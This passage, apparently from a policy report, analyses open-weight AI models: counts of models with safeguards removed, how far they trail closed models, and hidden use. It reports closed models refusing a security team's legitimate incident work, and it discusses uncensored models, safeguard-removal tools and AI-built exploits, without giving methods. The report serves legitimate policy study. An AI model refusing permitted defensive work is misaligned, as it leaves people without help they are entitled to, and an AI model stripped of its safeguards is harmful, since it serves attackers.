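Removals also lower later counts. One account in 10a Labs' data had 936 compressed copies, 11 per cent of the total, and has since disappeared from Hugging Face, though copies of its models remain elsewhere. Figures on removals would help analysts distinguish deletion from renaming. In a letter for the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face how many tools it had removed because they could make non-consensual intimate images.

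### Whether the counts show growing risk

Some security specialists read the counts as evidence of growing danger. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that frontier capability was now available to anyone "with no guardrails". His argument depends on the models' ability as well as their number, since one altered copy of a highly capable model could matter more than a thousand altered copies of a weak one. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, which was higher than the scores of two leading closed models of the time.

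10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that work with uncensored models. It classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious; the other 75 per cent could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, when the models became easier to install, months before the surge in new models. The number of models is therefore a poor guide even to how many applications people build with them.

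Others reply that many users simply want fewer needless refusals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, compares AI models to search engines and objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. Security researchers and police also have legitimate uses for models that don't refuse.

Hugging Face itself had this problem in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into its systems. The Stack reports that commercial American models blocked its security team's requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team instead analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. This is good evidence that needless refusals hinder legitimate work, but the team did not need a model with its safeguards removed.

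The other reply concerns marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Closed services can also cause harm at scale. A source cited in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) estimates that Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced 7,751 sexualised images in one hour in January 2026.

A simple formula shows what the argument depends on:

added harmful successes = n × h × (p₁ − p₀).

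Here n is the number of people using modified models, h is the fraction who intend harm, p₁ is their chance of success with a modified model, and p₀ is their chance with the best alternative. Suppose there are 100,000 users, 1 per cent intend harm, and 30 per cent of those succeed. The modified models add 50 successes if 25 per cent would have succeeded anyway, and 250 if only 5 per cent would have. The number of repositories matters only if it affects one of these quantities.

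Data on requests would help to estimate h, but they are rare because a model running on a private computer sends no record to the hub. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics set up its own image-editing tools on Hugging Face and found that 73 per cent of the requests they received were sexual. Of these, 83 per cent, or about 61 per cent of all requests, were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. People who use a free online image editor may differ greatly from those who download a language model.

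Measuring the difference p₁ − p₀ requires an experiment. Researchers could give similar groups of people the same safe stand-in for a harmful task, with one group using a modified model and the others using its unmodified parent, a closed model or only a search engine. If the group with the modified model did no better than the others, the added risk for that task would be small, however many modified models were on the hub. To test the claim about needless refusals, researchers could collect real requests that the original models refused and have independent reviewers judge how many were legitimate.

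## Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Removing a model's safeguards gives people only the abilities it already has, so the dangers and uses of open-weight models depend on how close they are to the best closed ones. Analysts usually express this gap as a capability lag, measured in months. Published estimates for 2026 range from about two to eight months, largely because analysts use different calculations and tests.

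### Comparing dates and dividing scores

The most direct calculation compares dates. An analyst takes a closed model that reached score s at time t, finds the first open-weight model to score at least s, and subtracts t from that model's release date. In this invented example, every model came out on the first of the month and the analyst is working on 1 July 2026:

| Closed model | Released | Score | First open-weight model to match it | Lag |
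|---|---|---:|---|---|
| A | January 2025 | 140 | May 2025 | 4 months |
| B | July 2025 | 147 | January 2026 | 6 months |
| C | January 2026 | 154 | None so far | At least 6 months |

The lag for C has not ended, but it is already at least 6 months. The two completed lags were 4 and 6 months, and their average of 5 months is too low because it leaves out C. The median of all three lags is safer because it is 6 months however long C takes.

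Leaving out unmatched models can also create a false trend. If a closed model came out three months ago, any open-weight model that has matched it did so within three months. A chart of only the matched models will therefore seem to show open-weight developers catching up faster in recent months.

The other calculation divides the current score gap by the rate of progress. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to a data insight Epoch AI published in September 2026. At that rate, a 7-point gap is equivalent to six months.

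Suppose scores in the example rise at the same rate, and the best open-weight model, released in April 2026, scores 152. It trails C by 2 points, or 1.7 months. If C's developer releases a model the next day that scores 161, the gap grows to 9 points and the estimated lag to 7.7 months, although no open-weight model has changed.

Real scores jump in the same way. The highest ECI score in October 2026 was 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Those 5 points immediately added more than four months to the estimated gap.

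Many published charts start from an open-weight model and look back to the first closed model that scored at least as high. For the open-weight model that scores 152, that closed model is C, so the look-back lag was three months at release and six by 1 July. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

On the same date, the open-weight models in the example are 1.7, 5 or 6 months behind, depending on how the lag is measured. Comparing dates shows how long an ability stayed under a provider's control, which is usually what policymakers want to know. Dividing the score gap shows how far ahead the best closed model is now, but assumes progress is steady.

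### Estimates from 2024 to mid-2026

In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. TIME gave the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, which matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that the same Llama model was only 71 days behind at release, a gap that goes back to mid-May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The two sources use different tests, but both figures can be right. Llama may have been the first open-weight model to match the original GPT-4 and also have gone well past it, roughly matching a closed model two months old.

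In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated a much shorter average lag of 3 months, or about 7 ECI points. This average goes back to January 2023, so it covers much of the period for which Epoch AI had earlier found a lag of about a year. Much of the difference must therefore come from the change of method.

In the next estimate, published in May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months and 8 points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It then averaged the results.

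The word "significantly" makes a large difference to the estimated lag. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI repeatedly draws random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates the scores. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If it needed the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months. That is close to the 6.9 months found by dividing 8 points by 14 points a year, so the generous 5 per cent rule accounts for most of the disagreement between the two calculations.

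Kimi K2.6, for example, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. But their uncertainty ranges, about 148 to 159 for Kimi and 151 to 161 for Gemini, overlap so much that the two models probably count as level under Epoch AI's rule.

Also in May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, twice Epoch AI's average. Epoch AI had no ECI score for that model at the time, so the estimates partly describe different models. CAISI also runs its own tests, including some it does not publish. On its scale, a model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model has a 50 per cent chance, the stronger one has a 91 per cent chance.

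Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, allows a better comparison because several organisations tested it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched it to earlier closed models overall and on cyber tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used short tasks and long simulated attacks. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) used the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

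| Test of GLM-5.2 | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---:|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber tests combined (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| All abilities combined (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

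For the same model, the longest estimated lag is about twice the shortest. An analyst who compares a 2025 estimate from one of these organisations with a 2026 estimate from another could easily find a trend that doesn't exist.

### Kimi K3 and the newest figures

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline largely on results from Arena, a site where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. It also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking.

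The lag was longer on a broader set of tests, where Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind at release. If the weights came out on 27 July as planned, the 95 days run from 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Counting to the launch of Kimi K3's online service instead would shorten the lag to 84 days, so analysts should state which date they used. The release date of the weights is the better choice for an open-weight model, because until then the developer controls access just as the provider of a closed model does.

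*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was much weaker at cyberattacks than the leading models. It never ran code of its choice on the target in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. It completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment doesn't estimate the lag in months, but its results make it unlikely that the American lead had disappeared.

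Forecasts that the lag would soon reach zero have also failed. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index, which reached zero on that date. Dborin did not trust the result, because the average lag over 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag on coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other measures it had grown moderately. Some of the 18 measures overlap, such as a mathematics test and an index of mathematics tests, so they are not all independent evidence.

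Mozilla made a similar calculation from the length of tasks that models can complete, using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, and the length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. The lag is therefore

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

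The length doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up with closed ones in about 11 months. Dborin's example is a good reason not to rely on this estimate, since a small change in either rate would change the date a lot.

The newest figures are for 3 December 2026, when Dborin's line reached zero. Raschka compares models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time, unlike the Intelligence Index, whose tests change between versions. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days before 3 December, so the lag was about three months. It was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights.

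The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

Even a common scale works poorly over long periods. As yaroslavvb points out, models from 2023 all score so low on today's difficult tests that their ranking is partly noise. SemiAnalysis, a research company, divides its comparison into eras and judges the first by four benchmarks that mattered at the time. This makes estimates of the lag within each era more reliable, but lags from different eras are harder to compare.

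### Training towards the tests

A developer can raise a benchmark score by training on similar questions, or on the questions themselves. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers put more effort into public benchmarks. If so, public benchmarks underestimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. The table compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 on five of CAISI's tests. The last column gives the ratio of their odds, p/(1 − p), to account for how little two scores can differ when both are near 100 per cent.

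| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5's odds ÷ GLM-5.2's |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 75.3% | 81.0% | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 91.4% | 95.5% | 2.0 |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | Yes | 21.4% | 40.7% | 2.5 |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | Yes | 39.3% | 70.5% | 3.7 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 41.7% | 78.0% | 5.0 |

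GPT-5.5's advantage is largest on the private test, which is consistent with Epoch AI's warning. But it is also large on the two public security tests, so GLM-5.2 may just be weaker at long, difficult tasks. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could write new questions as hard as those in a public benchmark and check whether open-weight models' scores fall more than closed models' scores.

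Some errors instead make open-weight models look weaker than they are. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower when CAISI did not use a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. A determined user with the weights could spend months improving a model's results.

### Different lags for different abilities

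Open-weight models' overall lag can be a poor guide to their lag in a particular skill. AISI found that they trailed closed models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. AISI treats its simulated attacks as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer simulated attacks. A model may also stall halfway through an attack because it can't plan over a long period, even if it has the necessary cyber skills.

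In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Mantell and Stewart report that Z.ai's newer model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between the closed models GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). They advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

The best closed models had reached 171 by then, 11 points ahead of GLM-5.3. Dividing by the general rate of 14 points a year would give a lag of more than nine months. But cyber scores had risen much faster, from GPT-5.4's 157 to 171 in about seven months. At that rate of two points a month, the lag is five and a half months, much closer to the result from comparing dates. Converting a score gap on one skill into a lag should therefore use the rate of progress on that skill.

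Lags are also fairly long outside cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an estimated lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In another test, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. None of the models reliably met its standards. According to Mantell and Stewart, the closed models did best on clearly defined tasks, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

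### Closed models held back from release

Public tests cannot cover models that a company keeps private. Raschka measures each lag from the day a closed model became publicly available and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI gives this as another reason its estimate may be too low.

If a closed developer kept a model private for c months and an open-weight developer did so for o months, the lag between the two developers is

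public lag + c − o.

If the public lag is three months, c = 3 and o = 0.5, the open-weight developer is actually 5.5 months behind. Outsiders rarely know c or o. The public lag still correctly measures how long customers of a closed service had an ability before anyone could download a model that had it.

Partial releases are harder to date. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but restricted access, mainly to let selected defenders find and fix flaws in important software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also independently build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws).

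Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's figures also put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 fairly close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's cyber index, and GLM-5.3 scored 160. An open-weight model showed the same kind of ability five months after Mythos Preview, but in late October, after six months, none had yet matched its score.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. They can use that time only if they know what the closed model can do. A restricted release helps only defenders with access, and if a company keeps a model entirely secret, others get no warning.

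### The wait for ordinary hardware

The best open-weight models are too large for ordinary computers. One of them, Ergo, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so even at 4 bits each its weights take up 550 gigabytes. A powerful consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take 18 cards.

Smaller models take longer to reach the same level. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best AI models within a year. That year starts when the first model reaches the level, so it includes the time a large open-weight model takes to catch up. If the large model takes three months, a small one would follow at most nine months later. The estimate is more than a year old and may no longer hold.

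This delay matters to someone who wants to run a model privately on a laptop, but much less to anyone who can rent a server, including attackers with modest budgets. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's longest simulated attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for either Claude Opus model. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each.

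### The wait for people to adopt a model

People may take much longer to start using a new model than developers take to publish it. The largest open-weight releases now exceed a trillion parameters, but small, older models still dominate downloads.

Strong test results do not guarantee adoption. At the start of 2026, Interconnects described downloads of new models from Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and NVIDIA as almost a rounding error compared with Qwen's. Meta's Llama models were still the most downloaded Western models, although Meta no longer updated or supported them.

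*The ATOM Report* treats the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024 as the turning point in Qwen's rise. The Qwen family passed Llama in total downloads a year later, 325.4 million to 323.7 million. A year probably overstates the delay, because cumulative totals favour older models. Suppose an old family has 300 million downloads and gains 10 million a month, while a new one starts from zero and gains 35 million a month. The new family leads in monthly downloads from the first month but needs 12 months to catch up in total.

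Comparing a model's monthly downloads with those of similarly sized models is a better way to measure adoption. An analyst could count the days from a model's release until it reaches, say, 10 per cent of the monthly downloads in its size class, and treat models that have not reached that share as unfinished cases, like closed model C. This measure would still miss people who use large models through online services instead of downloading them.

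The adoption delay matters most for assessing economic dependence. It offers little protection against rare but serious misuse, because a skilled attacker can download the model the day it is released.

### Chip controls

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag depends partly on Chinese developers' access to computing power. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. These figures are based on where the chips are located, so they do not show how much capacity Chinese companies rent abroad.

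The United States has now restricted remote access to advanced chips as well. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

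A simple model shows what this could do to the lag. Between releases, the look-back lag grows by one day each day. If a developer's model is L months behind at release and the next one comes T months later, the average lag over that time is

L + T/2.

If L is 2 months, roughly the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, doubling T from 6 to 12 months raises the average lag from 5 months to 8. The lag at release could also grow if Moonshot had less computing power for each model. But another developer might publish a better model in the meantime. It is also unclear which releases count as major, since Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro within about ten months in 2026.

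Ergo limits the initial effect a slowdown in China could have. Without any Chinese models, the lag on 3 December would have been 177 days instead of 93. This limit holds only if American developers keep publishing strong models, and most large American releases in 2026 were built on Chinese models.

### Distillation

Distillation from closed models may also help open-weight developers catch up. An unnamed US official told Reuters in November 2026 that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains Z.ai's results more simply, saying the company is very good at its work and has been developing language models longer than almost any competitor.

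The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on cyber exploits. Possibly, American providers block many requests to write exploits, so their models produce few examples to learn from. This is a guess, since a developer that spent less effort on cybersecurity would get similar results.

If distillation is important, closed providers could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking accounts that collect outputs, or by restricting access to their best models. A developer that relied on distillation alone would always lag, because it would have to wait until the closed model was available before collecting outputs and training its own. Developers could still eliminate the lag through independent research.

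### Developers who stop publishing weights

The lag can also grow when a capable developer keeps its next model closed. Meta, once the leading American publisher of open weights, offered Muse Spark only as a service in April 2026. Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 155.1. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, released later that month, scored 151.6, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the gap between the best open-weight and closed models would have been about 4 points instead of 8.

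Chinese developers also keep some models closed. Alibaba publishes the weights of most Qwen models, but not those of Qwen3-Max. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Developers may hold back more models as the models' cyber abilities improve, or because selling access is more profitable.

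Some developers have instead moved toward open weights. Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory resumed publishing weights in the summer of 2026, and Amazon released Ergo in December. Because the lag depends only on the best open-weight model, one strong developer that continues to publish can keep the lag at a few months even if most others stop.

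## Estimating use that the hub cannot see

A download count on Hugging Face includes only requests that reach Hugging Face. People and companies can get or use an open-weight model in many other ways, which makes the model look less popular than it is. Analysts estimate this hidden use from other evidence, such as traffic on services that run models and internet scans for exposed servers.

### Company caches and public mirrors

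Large companies often place their own server between their staff and the public hub. One option is Artifactory, made by the software company JFrog. According to JFrog's documentation, setting the variable HF_ENDPOINT makes Hugging Face's Python package send its requests to the Artifactory server instead of the hub. When the first programmer requests a model, Artifactory can fetch it from Hugging Face and keep a copy for everyone else.

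If fifty servers each check the hub for a model once a day, they add 1,500 downloads in a month. If they share a cache that checks once a day, they add only 30, and if the cache never checks again after its first download, they add one. Download counts therefore understate use by large, well-organised companies in particular, because they are more likely to use such caches.

The same setting can direct requests to a public mirror, such as HF-Mirror, which serves users in mainland China who can't reach Hugging Face directly. If a mirror keeps its own copies, the hub does not record later downloads. The hub can record them if the mirror forwards every request, but many users may appear to share one internet address, so removing repeat downloads by address would count those users as one.

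### Other libraries, cloud services and offline copies

**ModelScope**, Alibaba's model hub, has its own servers and download counts. Estimates that leave it out understate use in China. They probably also understate Chinese models' worldwide share, if developers in China favour domestic models.

Ollama has its own library too, and `ollama pull` downloads a model from there unless the model's name points to a Hugging Face repository. LM Studio fetches models from Hugging Face. Two hobbyists can therefore run the same model while the hub counts only the one who uses LM Studio. This undercount mostly affects small and quantized models.

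**Cloud providers** serve many customers from their own copies of a model. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from the MiniMax, Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families, and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry offers DeepSeek, according to *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, an article by 龙 on a Chinese financial news site. The hub misses the most use for very large models, because few customers can run those themselves.

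**File-sharing systems** such as BitTorrent let users copy pieces of a model directly from one another. Mistral released its first model through a BitTorrent link in 2023. This route matters most for leaked models and models that a hub has deleted.

**Offline machines** receive models on a disk or over an internal network. Banks, armed forces and hospitals have good reasons to work this way. 龙 cites a report by the investment bank UBS that describes a large global bank running Qwen on its own machines to limit spending on premium models such as Claude.

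These routes distort comparisons only if they hide a larger share of one model's use than of another's. Suppose the hub records 100 uses of each of two models, but this is half of the first model's use and a tenth of the second's. The true totals are 200 and 1,000, so the second model has 83 per cent of the combined use, compared with 50 per cent of the recorded use.

### A derivative that nobody published

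A family tree can miss models like Composer 2, a programming model from the American company Cursor. Cursor released it in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The company confirmed the connection after users noticed references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of further training. The first improved the model's general knowledge of code, and the second used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing. That figure compares how much computing the two companies used for training and does not measure how much of Composer's ability came from Kimi.

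Cursor did not need to download Kimi from Hugging Face. Willison (2026) quotes a statement from Moonshot that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for training and use. The venture investor Tunguz writes that Cursor launched Composer 2 to more than a million daily users. Some of them will have chosen other models in Cursor's editor, but even a fraction would be a large group. Kimi's count of published derivatives does not include Composer.

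Cursor later said openly that Composer 2.5 uses the same Kimi model. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. If that model replaces Composer, a large American company will stop depending on Chinese weights, but the hub's figures may not change.

### Token shares on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's data cover some of the use that the hub misses, because the service counts the text each model processes. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers over 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. Open-weight models' share grew to about a third by late 2025. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) reports a share of 69.1 per cent in June 2026, but that figure covers only tokens from named models.

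OpenRouter's customers are developers who want to switch easily between models. A company that uses only Claude or GPT can buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, so open-weight models probably make up a larger share of use on OpenRouter than across all online services.

Token counts also give more weight to work that uses long inputs, such as programming. An average request in late 2025 contained about 5,400 tokens, but programming requests often included more than 20,000 tokens of input alone. Token shares can also depend heavily on a few large customers. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found in OpenRouter data that the average account sent 79.4 per cent of its tokens to a single model, so the shares could shift noticeably if a few large customers changed their preferred model.

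Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay, such as interactive fiction, made up about 52 per cent of open-weight models' tokens, and programming another 15 to 20 per cent. The exact percentages are uncertain because OpenRouter classified only about 0.25 per cent of prompts, and these came from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. These users are also unlikely to resemble organisations such as a bank that runs Qwen to sort documents.

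Small models also appear much less popular on OpenRouter than on the hub. Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost token share on OpenRouter during 2025, while those below 10 billion account for about three-quarters of the downloads in *The ATOM Report*. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that people often run small models themselves, so total use of these models may have grown even as their share on OpenRouter fell.

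### Xiaomi's free model

The phone maker Xiaomi released the open-weight model MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025. By January 2026, Xiaomi's models accounted for 27.2 per cent of the open-weight tokens in OpenRouter's data, but *The ATOM Report* found no corresponding rise in Hugging Face downloads.

Price is a likely reason. Xiaomi's *MiMo Public Beta Free Access Extended* announced that developers could use the model free through the company's API until 20 January. Xiaomi's changelog shows that billing began on 26 January. OpenRouter's *Xiaomi* page also listed a free version. In a snapshot of OpenRouter's rankings from soon after the release, MiMo-V2-Flash topped one list of models with a 10.7 per cent share, about twice that of Claude Opus 4.5, an expensive closed model.

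The model's size was another reason not to download it. Its 309 billion parameters take up about 155 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Developers would have had to rent or buy a powerful server to run it themselves, but they could call Xiaomi's for free.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that, across models on OpenRouter, a 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. This seems to count against the price explanation, but the relationship comes from models with a price, and free access can attract experiments that nobody would pay for.

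Xiaomi's popularity also outlasted the first free period. One of its models was among the five with the most weekly tokens on OpenRouter in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Xiaomi had run another free trial, ending on 2 April, through several coding tools. An analyst could separate trial use from lasting demand by comparing the model's weekly tokens before and after each free period.

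The five leading models in July were all Chinese and open-weight. None was a Qwen model, even though Qwen led Hugging Face downloads by a wide margin that year.

### Llama's disappearance from the token data

Meta's share of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August, according to *The ATOM Report*. Llama was still the base for about a tenth of new derivatives on Hugging Face.

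The zero probably does not mean that nobody used the models. OpenRouter gave the report data for only the ten most-used open-weight models each month, so a developer whose models all rank below tenth is shown with zero use. If the tenth model had a 2 per cent share, for example, four Llama models just below it could have almost 8 per cent between them. *State of AI* ranks Meta third among open-weight developers, with 3.96 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025, but that total does not show how many came after August.

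Llama's share of these tokens on OpenRouter did fall, from more than a third at the start of the year. The difference between tokens and derivatives may come from the effort of switching models. A customer of an online service can often switch by editing one line of code, while someone who has fine-tuned Llama must train and test a replacement.

Counting only the leading developers can also change a comparison between countries. In *State of AI*, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0 per cent of all weekly tokens and other open-weight models 13.7 per cent. But Chinese companies accounted for 69 per cent of the ten largest open-weight developers' tokens over the same year. The weekly average gives a week with few tokens in 2024 the same weight as a week with many in late 2025. The list of ten also leaves out smaller developers, many of whom may be outside China.

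### Figures from cloud platforms and coding tools

Vercel, which hosts web applications, reported that open-weight models handled nearly a third of its AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙. That is less than half of OpenRouter's 69.1 per cent for the same month, but Vercel counted requests while OpenRouter counted tokens, and their customers probably differ. If the customers were the same, the average request to an open-weight model would have to contain about 4.5 times as many tokens as one to a closed model to explain the gap.

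The coding tool Kilo Code reports that open-weight models accounted for 65.7 per cent of its users' tokens in a count from after July 2026, up from 0.6 per cent on 30 June 2025. This is close to OpenRouter's share but does not independently confirm it. Kilo Code was at the top of OpenRouter's list of its largest public applications, so some of the same tokens may be in both datasets.

Amazon's and Microsoft's menus show which models their customers can use, but not how much they use them. Request totals from the two companies would be valuable because their customers include many large businesses that may never use OpenRouter.

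### Scanning the internet for model servers

Researchers can find some privately run models by looking for servers that accept requests from anyone. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but its standard setup in Docker, a common tool for installing server software, can open it to the internet without a password.

For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet's standard (IPv4) addresses almost every day for a year to February 2026. When an address responded like an Ollama server, they requested its list of installed models. They found 152,137 such addresses over the year, but only 16,059 on the last day. About a quarter appeared on only one day, and on an average day roughly 6 per cent of the exposed addresses were new.

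SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes an earlier scan that found 175,108 hosts over 293 days. Both cumulative figures differ from the number of servers running at one time, and they can count a computer several times if its internet address changes. In the SentinelLABS data, 13 per cent of hosts produced nearly 76 per cent of the observations, so a small share of long-lived servers dominates any count of daily activity.

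Both studies rank Llama as the most common model family, ahead of Qwen2. In Xu and colleagues' data, the "llama" family accounts for 46.3 per cent of all listings, where a listing is one model on one server for one day. This label evidently refers to a model's architecture rather than its developer. Hugging Face's SmolLM2-135M has more listings than the whole third-ranked family but no family of its own in the table, so it must be counted under "llama", whose architecture it shares.

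The individual model names give a better estimate of Meta's share. Four Meta models in the top ten together account for 11 per cent of all listings. Subtracting the SmolLM2 and Mistral models in the top ten from the "llama" total leaves 35 per cent. Meta's share is therefore between about 11 and 35 per cent, compared with zero in the OpenRouter series.

A listing shows that a model is installed but not whether anyone uses it. The server's owner may not have chosen the model, because an exposed Ollama server can let strangers install models. By January 2026, SmolLM2-135M was the most common model in the scan, appearing on about 6,400 servers a day. It is only 271 megabytes and has limited abilities, so many of these copies could be from tests or automatic installations.

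The scans miss every server behind a firewall, which should include most of those run by careful companies. They also cover only Ollama, and Xu and colleagues warn against applying the results to other server software such as vLLM. Estimating the total number of Ollama servers would require knowing what fraction is exposed. Based on the 16,059 servers found on the last day, the total would be about 1.6 million if one in 100 were exposed and 16 million if one in 1,000 were.

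### Pull counts and surveys

Ollama's library shows pull counts for each model, and ModelScope shows downloads. Changes in these figures can indicate whether a model is gaining users outside Hugging Face. Adding them to Hugging Face's total would mix different counting rules and double-count anyone who gets the same model from two sites. It is safer to calculate each model's share on each site separately. If Qwen leads on all of them, its lead does not depend on the choice of site.

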